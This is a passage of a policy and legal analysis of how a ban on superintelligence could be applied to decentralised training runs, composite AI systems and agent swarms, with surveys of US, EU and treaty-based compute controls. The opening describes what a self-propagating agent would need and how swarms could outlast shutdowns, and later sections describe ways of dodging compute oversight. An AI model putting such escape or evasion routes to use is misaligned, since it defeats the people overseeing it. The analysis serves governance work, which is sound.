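The agent would also need an account with a hosting company, some way to pay and a spare copy in case the company closed the account. A human accomplice could provide all three, which seems a more likely start for such an agent than an unaided escape. (Whether the law could treat the agent itself as a party is a separate question.)

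Moltbook offers a little evidence about what happens to agents when their owners lose interest. Of the 629 agents that Li classified as autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 never posted again in the later part. Li suspects that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. The agents may have kept running elsewhere, but they could not return to Moltbook after the shutdown unless somebody logged them in.

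A swarm could survive the loss of individual agents if the others replaced them quickly enough. Suppose a swarm starts with 100 copies, and each creates an average of 1.2 new copies before being shut down. After ten generations there will be about 620. If the average is 0.8, there will be about 11, and the swarm will soon die out. People could therefore stop a swarm without finding every copy at once, by keeping the average below one.

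## Whom a prohibition could name

A ban on superintelligence has to apply to someone. For decentralised runs, composite systems and swarms, it could name whoever starts a training run, the run's coordinator, the compute contributors, the publisher of the weights, the builder of an orchestrator, or the end users. A treaty could also bind states. But it makes little sense to forbid people to create superintelligence if they can't know that it is near or do anything to prevent it, and no authority can enforce a ban against people it can't find.

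### The candidates

Whoever starts a training run can easily know whether it will cross a compute threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which anyone can calculate before the run begins. It is much harder to predict whether the model will outperform humans. The starter can prevent the crossing by not starting the run, and is usually easy to find, because anyone who needs strangers' hardware has to advertise for it. But if someone plans a run with half this much compute, others may continue it from the last saved copy and cross the threshold. The starter never intended that and may be unable to stop them.

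While a training run lasts, its coordinator is best placed to comply with a prohibition, because it can test each saved copy of the model and can usually end the official run, as Covenant AI could have done with Covenant-72B. Coordinators cannot hide completely, since contributors must know where to send their results. But a coordinator can use a pseudonym or live in a country that ignores foreign courts. A prohibition on coordinators would also not cover a fully decentralised run, which would have no coordinator.

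A compute contributor can work out the planned size of a run if the organisers publish the number of parameters and tokens. Whether the contributor can also find out what the model can do depends on the training method. Everyone who joined the Covenant-72B run held the whole model and could have tested it, whereas a contributor who holds only a few layers, as in Pluralis's runs, has no complete model to test. Neither kind of contributor could prevent much by leaving, since the run would continue without them. Public payment records can show that an account contributed, but not necessarily who owns it.

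A cloud company that rents out machines may know even less. Kryś and colleagues warn of *compute structuring*, in which a developer splits one run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies to avoid oversight. Each company then sees an ordinary customer with a job well below the threshold. The traffic between the jobs may not attract attention either, since INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

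Publishers of a model's weights can test the model first and decide not to release it. They are often easy to find because they want the credit. After publication they can prevent nothing, and they cannot foresee every system that others will build from the model.

The builder of an orchestrator can test the combination, which the vendors cannot do, and can switch it off. A start-up that sells a composite system is easy to find because it has an address and a bank account, but someone who combines models at home is much harder to find. The end user of a swarm is even less able to know what it does. A person who asked an agent to compare train fares may never learn what it did with thousands of other agents, and can prevent only that one agent from taking part.

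The draft international agreement on superintelligence would bind states because they are easy to find and can force people on their own territory to stop. But a state that promises to prevent superintelligence must still decide which of its residents to give orders to, so it needs a domestic definition even with a treaty.

### Developers in American law

No law now in force prohibits superintelligence. Several laws require transparency from developers of the largest models, and anyone drafting a ban would probably start from the definitions in those laws. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier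 AI* report.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The person must also have used, or intend to use, at least that much computing power on the model.

This last condition could leave a decentralised run with no frontier developer. If 200 contributors each supply 0.5% of a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP, each has used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so none is a frontier developer. The coordinator initiated the training, but it is less clear whether it "used" the contributors' machines. A company that trains on rented GPUs has surely used them, and a coordinator that pays contributors directly is in much the same position. The argument is weaker if the contributors are volunteers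 or a blockchain pays them.

A law can avoid this problem by treating the contributors as one person. California's act doesn't define "person". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a developer in nearly the same way, but it extends "person" to any "group of persons acting in concert". Together, the 200 contributors have used enough computing power, and because they share a goal and follow the same rules, they plausibly act in concert even if they have never spoken. Thousands of people whose agents happen to meet on a message board have no common plan, so a court would probably find it harder to call them a group.

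The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers groups acting in concert, and its definition of a developer is broader. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power" above 10²⁶ operations. The threshold applies to the training run, regardless of how much of the computing power the person used. On a literal reading, someone who contributes eight GPUs "trains" the model and is therefore a frontier developer. That would close the gap in California's wording but give a very small participant the same status as the coordinator. A court might well decide that "trains" means more than supplying a small part of the hardware.

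The New York and Illinois definitions of "person" both end with "any other nongovernmental organization" or group, so they seem to exclude governments. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research, and a public research consortium called Empire AI. These exemptions make sense in a transparency law aimed at companies, but in a prohibition they would let a public body build systems that companies could not.

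New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a single contributor in Buffalo might bring a worldwide training run under it. The state could still have trouble collecting a penalty from the other contributors.

### A network with no revenue

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for *large* frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are people or companies under common control. Independent contributors don't control one another or the coordinator, so a court would not combine their revenues on this basis. A network that gives its model away and pays contributors in newly created tokens might have no revenue.

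New York's original test would have worked better here. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that test counted a company as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing. At Covenant-72B's estimated rental cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $400 million to $600 million, which would have exceeded the limit if the law treated all participants' spending as one developer's. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, the 2026 amendment replaced the computing-cost test with the revenue test and brought the law closer to California's.

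The definitions also do not specify how to count a group's revenue. If 200 contributors are one "person", that person's revenue could mean what the network earns or what all its members earn from all their businesses. On the second reading, a single large cloud company among the contributors could push the whole group above $500 million.

A network below the revenue limit would still have to publish a short report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But New York's main penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, mentions only large frontier developers. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and might then require more legislation. A revenue limit spares small firms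 the paperwork, but a ban has no similar reason to include one, since a superintelligence would be no safer if its developers had little revenue.

### Providers and consortia in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates the *provider* of a general-purpose model. *Recital 23*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a person, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". The definition therefore sets no minimum revenue.

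In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it would apply the definition of a provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) adds that this depends on the facts and on the members' contracts with each other. A website does not become the provider merely by hosting the model file.

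These rules already seem to cover a decentralised run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, unless it has only narrow abilities. Training Covenant-72B took almost five times that. If Covenant AI made the weights available in the EU, it was probably the provider, because it coordinated the run and published the weights. An open licence can exempt a provider from some documentation requirements, but not from having a copyright policy or publishing a summary of the training data.

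The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, and its provider must assess and reduce the risks even if the weights are open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. This notification duty is a useful precedent for a ban because it can begin before the model reaches the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

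The EU definition has two weaknesses as the basis for a prohibition. First, it depends on someone placing the model on the market, so a collective that trained a dangerous model but never offered it to anyone in the EU might have no provider. Second, whether the provider is a coordinator or a consortium depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is sensible for deciding who should write a summary of the training data, but much less acceptable for deciding who goes to prison. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

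### People who modify a model

Someone who retrains an existing model may also become a provider. The Commission treats them as one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original figure use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider may still have duties.

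A third of the original training compute is a very high threshold. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a modifier would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴, or four times as much as the entire Covenant-72B run. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. The Commission could argue that removing them significantly changes the systemic risk, but the compute used would fall below its indicative threshold.

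A series of modifiers could also cross a compute threshold without any of them doing very much. Suppose a model starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and nine teams improve it in turn, each adding 30% to the total so far. The total reaches

10²⁴ × 1.3⁹ ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the EU's line for systemic risk. If each team compares its work with the model it received, none exceeds a third. The same problem could arise at 10²⁶ in California and New York, where the last modifier would not personally have used enough computing power.

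Wording proposed in the Illinois General Assembly would have addressed modifiers expressly. It would have relieved original developers, including publishers of open weights, of responsibility for versions made by unconnected people, and treated those people as developers if they met the definition themselves. A modifier who used little computing power could still have argued that the definition did not apply. The enacted definition omits the proposed wording on modifiers.

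### When nobody trains anything

A composite system can be built without new training, as Land's puzzle-solving system was. The three state laws count the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but not for sending questions to a finished model. The builder of such a system therefore uses zero training FLOP, and a compute threshold never applies to the system, however capable it becomes.

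The EU's method of counting computing power is broader but leads to the same result. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it includes the computing power used to generate training data or to merge the weights of several models into a new one. Merging three open models into a single file would therefore count, but combining the answers of three separate models doesn't create a new model. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this power doesn't obviously cover such a combination because it applies to individual models.

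Adding up the training compute of every model in a system could bring ordinary users under frontier AI laws. Suppose three ordinary chatbots each took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A dentist who used all three to draft letters would have a "system" totaling 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would have to check whether those laws applied. The total would also be a poor measure of capability, since three models that fail on the same tasks are barely better than one.

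A rule for composite systems would have to depend on something else, such as results on capability tests or how much computing power the system uses while it runs. Both are harder to apply, because the builder can't know test results without building at least a trial version, and heavy use of computing power may only mean that a system has many customers.

The state laws mention combinations in a way that helps the vendors. They define "deploy" to include making a model available for "combination with other software", so the lawmakers plainly expected people to combine models. But their definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". Anthropic supplied one of the 29 candidate answers in Land's system. If a similar system caused a disaster, a vendor in that position could argue, perhaps correctly, that its contribution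 was not material.

### Three cases

The table applies the definitions to a decentralised run just above 10²⁶ FLOP, a start-up that combines three vendors' models without training anything, and a swarm that thousands of people run on the same open-weight model. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no court has yet decided a case like these.

| Law | Decentralised run | Start-up with three vendors' models | Swarm with thousands of users |
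|---|---|---|---|
| California | The coordinator, if it "used" the contributors' computing power; probably no single contributor | Each vendor for its own model, if above 10²⁶ FLOP; nobody for the combination | The model's developer, if the model is above 10²⁶ FLOP; no user |
| New York | The coordinator, or the contributors as a group acting in concert; no "large" developer without the revenue | As in California | As in California, unless the users' own agents retrain the model on a huge scale |
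| Illinois | As in New York, and possibly each contributor separately | As in California | As in New York |
| EU | Usually the coordinator, otherwise the consortium, if the model reaches the EU market | The vendors as providers of models; the start-up as provider of an AI system | The model's developer as provider; professional users as *deployers*; nobody for hobbyists' agents |

The EU AI Act defines a *deployer* as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If hobbyists ran a swarm of agents, the Act's rules for deployers would therefore not apply to most of them.

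The definitions work best for the decentralised run, even though lawmakers wrote them with companies in mind. Someone usually initiates a run, and "initiated the training" describes that person well. For the start-up, EU law at least identifies who put the combination on the market, but the resulting duties are those for AI systems and are unrelated to a limit on superintelligence. For the swarm, the laws mostly apply to a developer who has already lost control of the model. If the model were Kimi K2.5, even the developer would fall outside the American definitions, because the model's training used less than a tenth of the required computing power.

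### Banning the outcome

A prohibition does not have to copy any of these definitions. The coordinator of a decentralised run might be trying to build a superintelligence, while ten of the run's 200 contributors know the plan and the other 190 believe they are helping to train a medical assistant.

The broadest ban would forbid anyone to help create a superintelligence, whatever the method and whatever they knew. The Sanders–Casar rule that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence comes close to this if courts read "develop" broadly. Such a ban would cover training runs, composite systems and swarms, and nobody could escape it by redesigning the technology.

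It would also make all 200 contributors criminals. This conflicts with the principle of *fair notice*, that people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. The 190 had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong, and a threat of 20 years in prison can't deter someone who doesn't know it applies. The threat might still deter honest people from lending their computers to any project, including a real medical one.

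The difficulty is worse in a swarm, where 4,000 agents might be harmless together and 5,000 might be superintelligent. The owner of the last agent to join did the same thing as every other owner, so it would be arbitrary to punish only that owner and absurd to punish everyone. The offence would also be complete only once the superintelligence existed, when prosecution might no longer be much use. A ban on attempts would let the authorities act earlier, but an attempt normally requires intent, which most of these owners lack.

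### Banning knowing contribution

A narrower law could forbid people to supply computing power, models or code if they know the result will be a superintelligence. In the example, it would apply to the coordinator and ten contributors, but not to the 190.

The run might also survive. If the ten left, it would lose 5% of its computing power and could probably replace them within days. The coordinator would also have a strong reason to keep future contributors ignorant. A network that splits the model's layers among its members already prevents them from testing the whole model, and vague announcements could hide what it is for. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it would be hard to prove against someone who never asked what a popular project was for.

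Public notice would make this version much stronger. An authority could announce that a named run was approaching the prohibited line and give contributors two days to disconnect. Anyone who stayed would be contributing knowingly. The 190 would have a fair chance to obey, and the run would lose most of its hardware if they did. But the authority would have to discover the run first, and contributors could plausibly claim to have missed the notice unless the network's own software displayed it.

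A ban on knowing contribution works reasonably well for a composite system, because the builder can measure what the combination does. The vendors would rarely know enough for the ban to apply to them, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to question every customer. In a swarm, it may be that nobody knows what the whole can do. The ban would then bind no one, even if the swarm were extremely dangerous.

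### A duty for whoever has control

A law could also require whoever can stop a run or system to stop it before it crosses the line. In this case the duty would fall mainly on the coordinator, and also on the validator's operator if that is someone else. Either could end the official run, so binding them would achieve more than binding the ten knowing contributors.

Lawmakers could adapt the idea of control from the existing definition of an affiliate, which covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This matters for networks whose formal rules conceal who is in charge. If the holders of Bittensor's three keys had always followed one person's wishes, that person would have had control without holding a key. Courts would need evidence of actual control, since founders and large investors often have influence without being able to stop anything.

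The obvious way to evade such a duty is to give up control. A coordinator could publish the code, destroy its keys and truthfully tell the court that it could no longer stop the run. Long's Protocol Learning is designed so that nobody can stop a run. The people who built the most dangerous kind of network would therefore have the best defence.

A law could close this loophole by forbidding anyone to *start* a run above some lower compute threshold unless an identifiable person could stop it. Whoever starts the run would know its planned size in advance, which satisfies fair notice, and would still control it when the duty applied. The rule would also need to cover people who extend a run, or a series of people could extend a small run past the threshold.

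Applied consistently, though, this rule would also prohibit open weights above the same threshold, since publishing a model's weights gives up control of it. A hospital that wants to run a powerful model on its own machines would have to do without one or trust a company not to withdraw it. Legislators might accept this restriction for models near superintelligence, but they would have a much weaker case for it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

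Composite systems need a different trigger because they may involve no training. A law could require builders to test the whole system before offering it to the public, and to withhold it if the results reach a set level. One full run of Land's system on the public puzzles cost about $2,400, which a start-up can afford. Tests for superintelligence would be far broader and more expensive, and no agreed set exists. If the official test left out an important ability, an honest builder could pass it and still release a superintelligent system.

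### Innocent contributors and unbound swarms

The three versions are easier to reconcile if the law separates an order to stop from a punishment. Fair notice matters most when someone may go to prison. A contributor who has done nothing wrong can still reasonably be required to disconnect a machine, just as residents may have to leave their street while the police deal with a bomb. The outcome could therefore justify a stop order against anyone, but punishment would require that the person controlled the project or chose to continue after notice. In a narrower setting, the California Legislature already protects honest mistakes by exempting reasonable, good-faith statements from its rule against misleading ones.

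This combination would leave few loopholes in a decentralised run that has a coordinator, and it would treat the 190 misled contributors fairly. It would also cover a start-up that sells a composite system, as far as the tests allow. It fits a swarm less well. If the agents depend on a central site such as Moltbook, the site's operators have some control and the law can bind them. If the agents contact one another directly, each owner controls only one small part. A stop order could lawfully apply to all five thousand owners, but somebody would have to find the owners and deliver the order to them, and any owner who never received it could keep running an agent without committing an offence.

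## Enforcing a ban through chips, hosting and network services

A government that cannot find the five thousand owners of a swarm may still be able to find the companies that supply them. Decentralised runs, composite systems and swarms all need chips, and most also need rented machines, file storage or a way to pay. The suppliers are far fewer than their customers, and they have offices and bank accounts. A government could apply a ban to these suppliers without deciding who "developed" the AI.

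### The draft international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The parties would be states. Each would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft has three limits on training:

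- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must approve it in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody needs permission.

The ban's limit on training compute is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill, and training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and better methods will get more out of the same compute. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

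Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. This spares governments from arguing with each other about motives, but in a criminal court it would be unfair to contributors who thought they were training a medical assistant.

To enforce the limits, states would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would register the clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips, although some would have to use them remotely. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so at half of full speed the largest unregistered cluster could manage

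16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

It would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The registry would be least reliable for clusters just above the threshold. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously. A state that suspected a secret site could request a *challenge inspection*, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The limit of 20 inspections per country per year would also be low for a run with dozens of sites. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb the hardware. This threat is credible against one large data centre, but much less credible against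 a few machines in each of thirty countries.

Covenant-72B would have needed approval under these rules, since its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Each contributor would also have had to register, because its eight B200s have more memory than 16 H100s. The machines in the Pluralis-8B run were mostly much smaller, but the draft also treats chips as one cluster if their owners network them "to perform workloads together". This definition covers home computers on different continents, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to discover that the computers were working together.

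### Open weights and research

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights. When they wrote, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were open. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP in a run. This limit would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards. No article in the draft expressly forbids publishing the weights of a permitted model.

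The draft is much stricter about research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could match what a run at the 10²⁴ limit achieves today. States would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and decentralised training that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities. They would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the technical body prohibited. Much of Pluralis's work would probably fall under these restrictions.

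Officials would enforce restrictions on AI research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But people outside those companies did much of the work on decentralised training, so officials would have to monitor more people than that. A new approach to AI might also need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

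Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they point to an American precedent from 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

### How scattered training weakens oversight

Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication training to undermine controls on compute in several ways. One is compute structuring, the splitting of a run among cloud companies. Small sites are also harder to detect, and if the participants don't use a central machine, the authorities may have no single place to shut the run down.

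Cloud companies might detect a training run split among them, but they would have to share and compare information on how much data their customers exchange and with whom. Kryś and colleagues thought that work on identity checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly.

They still expect chip controls to be useful, because the new methods change where the chips can be without reducing how many a run needs. They suggest that export controls could also cover chips' memory and the networking equipment inside servers. If decentralised models stay far behind the frontier while defences improve, they think governments may not need to intervene at all.

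Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives a more optimistic view from researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, however many sites they spread it over, and that cloud companies know who is renting large amounts. Their argument is convincing for frontier models but less reassuring for a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, only about twice the compute that a few dozen participants used to train Covenant-72B.

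### Registries, rewards and inspections

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, another MIRI paper, concludes from simulations that a determined developer could defeat existing and proposed thresholds with clusters too small to require registration. He then rates six possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
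|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements rather than measurements. He favours a chip registry partly because scattered training is inefficient, so a developer who scatters a run needs more chips in total and has more of them to hide.

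In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Using several servers can narrow down the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes location checks as a new method that, unlike the established method of on-site inspection, is not invasive.

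Rahman notes that many of the chips people already own lack the firmware needed for the checks and would not be covered before they wore out. Other hardware controls are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. It finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature.

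Registries may also omit consumer GPUs, the hardware volunteers are most likely to own. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B used them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such agreements, excludes consumer GPUs and leaves open whether they could be used to break a treaty.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A secret run at many sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman's proposal is modelled on the American programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Rewards would work less well against a state's secret project, whose staff might fear for their families, so Scher and colleagues would also offer asylum. The owners in a swarm may not know of anything to report.

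The memory limit works because a model has to fit into the memory of the machines that train it. Rahman estimates that a limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s would force a secret developer to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, which gives inspectors and informants more chances to notice. Scher and colleagues' draft now includes this limit. Inspecting one site might expose the others, but some training methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

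He rejects bandwidth caps because anyone who can afford expensive chips can also afford a fast connection, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. Caps low enough to hinder training would slow everyone's internet far below present speeds. Monitoring traffic would achieve even less, because most traffic is encrypted and low-communication training can run on an ordinary household's bandwidth.

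### Cloud, storage, repositories and payment

Cloud companies could help enforce a ban immediately. According to Ansari, their billing records already show which chips a customer rents and for how long. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide what they are doing.

For a decentralised run, these records would reveal contributors who rent their machines but not those who own them. A composite system as cheap to run as Land's might not stand out in the records. Its builder depends more on the vendors, which can close accounts. Cloud companies could also refuse to host a large swarm, but they cannot control agents on home computers.

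Storage companies have less power to enforce a ban, because customers can move to another provider, as Covenant-72B's contributors could have done. A composite system needs very little storage. A swarm may need a shared message board, and taking a site like Moltbook offline would at least separate its agents for a while.

Model repositories such as Hugging Face matter most before a model has spread. They could make a dangerous model harder for a swarm's operators to obtain by refusing to host it. But once people have copies, they can share them in other ways. A repository could not have kept Covenant-72B from its contributors, who already had it. A composite system built on closed models doesn't need a repository at all.

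Payment is a good point of control when people take part for money. Contributors who rent expensive machines would soon leave if no exchange converted their tokens into ordinary currency. An agent without an owner would also struggle to rent a machine if it couldn't pay. But cutting off payments would not stop volunteers, such as Moltbook's users, who connected their agents without being paid. Blocking a composite system's payments would add little, since its vendors can already cut it off.

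All these companies also serve millions of innocent customers. A storage company that receives an encrypted file may be unable to tell whether it contains a training update or a family's photographs. An order to cut off a named account would be much easier to obey than a general duty to prevent superintelligence. (How far a service is legally answerable for its users is a separate question.)

### Running models instead of training them

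Land did not train a model, and most people who run agents don't either. They need *inference*, the running of finished models, which the draft agreement would generally allow. At a declared data centre, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They might require slow cables between the chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference does. But ten thousand agents exchanging short messages could still work well over those cables.

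If those agents together became superintelligent, the state would be breaking its promise to prevent superintelligence "by any means", but inspectors would have no FLOP threshold they could use to detect the breach. The technical body could study how new prompting methods increase models' abilities and then change the rules, but somebody might already have built the system by then.

Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. They say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously, which is partly why they proposed stopping early. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that using existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved considerably since, so that judgement is harder to rely on now.

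*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a more invasive approach, in which software would check every prompt, output and tool call for signs of forbidden research. This would include a hospital's questions about its patients. The method would work poorly on a composite system whose models run in different data centres, because the software at each centre would have access to only part of the work. It could also miss a swarm that became dangerous through many ordinary tasks, since it looks only for forbidden topics.

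The hardware limits would still restrict the largest open models. Even compressed, the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes of memory in 16 H100s, so its users would generally need a declared facility, where the authorities could switch the model off. But models that fit on a consumer graphics card have been only about a year behind the best ones, and thousands of people could run those at home without registering anything.

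### Would governing compute mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to this whole approach, arguing that governing compute means governing all computing. Computers are general-purpose, so the same chip can train a language model, forecast the weather or render a video game.

Parts of the draft agreement support his objection. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers. They also say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their definition may include hardware built for another purpose and later adapted. The draft would require permission to sell ordinary advanced chips to countries outside the agreement.

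Proponents reply that the controls can be narrow in practice. Today's AI chips are recognisable by their large, fast memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft would leave sales of ordinary chips between member countries unrestricted. Very few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so a government can monitor those chips without inspecting people's laptops.

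This is a good answer as long as dangerous AI needs expensive hardware. If training became three times more efficient every year, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable, so they want to restrict research. Their answer to Mueller therefore depends on governments controlling what scientists may study and publish, which many people would find at least as objectionable as controls on their computers.

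Even a successful research ban would leave in place the models that already run on home computers. If a large enough swarm of those models could become superintelligent, registering data centres would not prevent it. Mueller's objection would then be right about swarms, even if it were wrong about training.

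## How courts have treated networks without an operator

If a government tried to enforce a ban on superintelligence against organisers and suppliers, many would argue in court that nobody runs the network, or that they only supplied a part of it. Lawyers have made similar arguments for 25 years, first about music sharing and later about trading and hiding cryptocurrency. American judges have mostly doubted the claim that nobody is in charge, but they have recently become more sympathetic to suppliers.

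### File sharing

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs directly from one another's computers. It kept a central index of who had which songs but stored none of the music. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court found that Napster was probably liable, because it knew about the piracy, could block the users responsible and had a financial interest in the traffic. Napster could not filter out the songs well enough to satisfy the courts and shut down the service that July. Without the index, its users could no longer find each other's files.

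Later services had no central index. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users' computers search one another, so closing the companies would not have stopped the sharing. The Supreme Court still ruled in 2005 that a jury could find them liable for *inducement*, actively encouraging others to break the law. The companies had advertised to users of earlier piracy services, declined to filter out illegal copies and relied on heavy use of the software for their income. Grokster closed that November under a settlement, and people went on sharing files with other programs.

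The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, a company much further from the piracy. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on particular connections. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

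On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did too little to prevent it. Cox had sent warnings to infringers, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. According to *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the decision upset decades of lower-court rulings that had based liability on knowledge.

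The other two justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too narrow. They would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help the wrongdoing succeed. In their view, a court can sometimes infer this intent from very specific knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox knew which connection a pirate had used, but not which person in a household or coffee shop was responsible. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would protect even a company that sold a connection to a customer who admitted that his last provider had cut him off for piracy.

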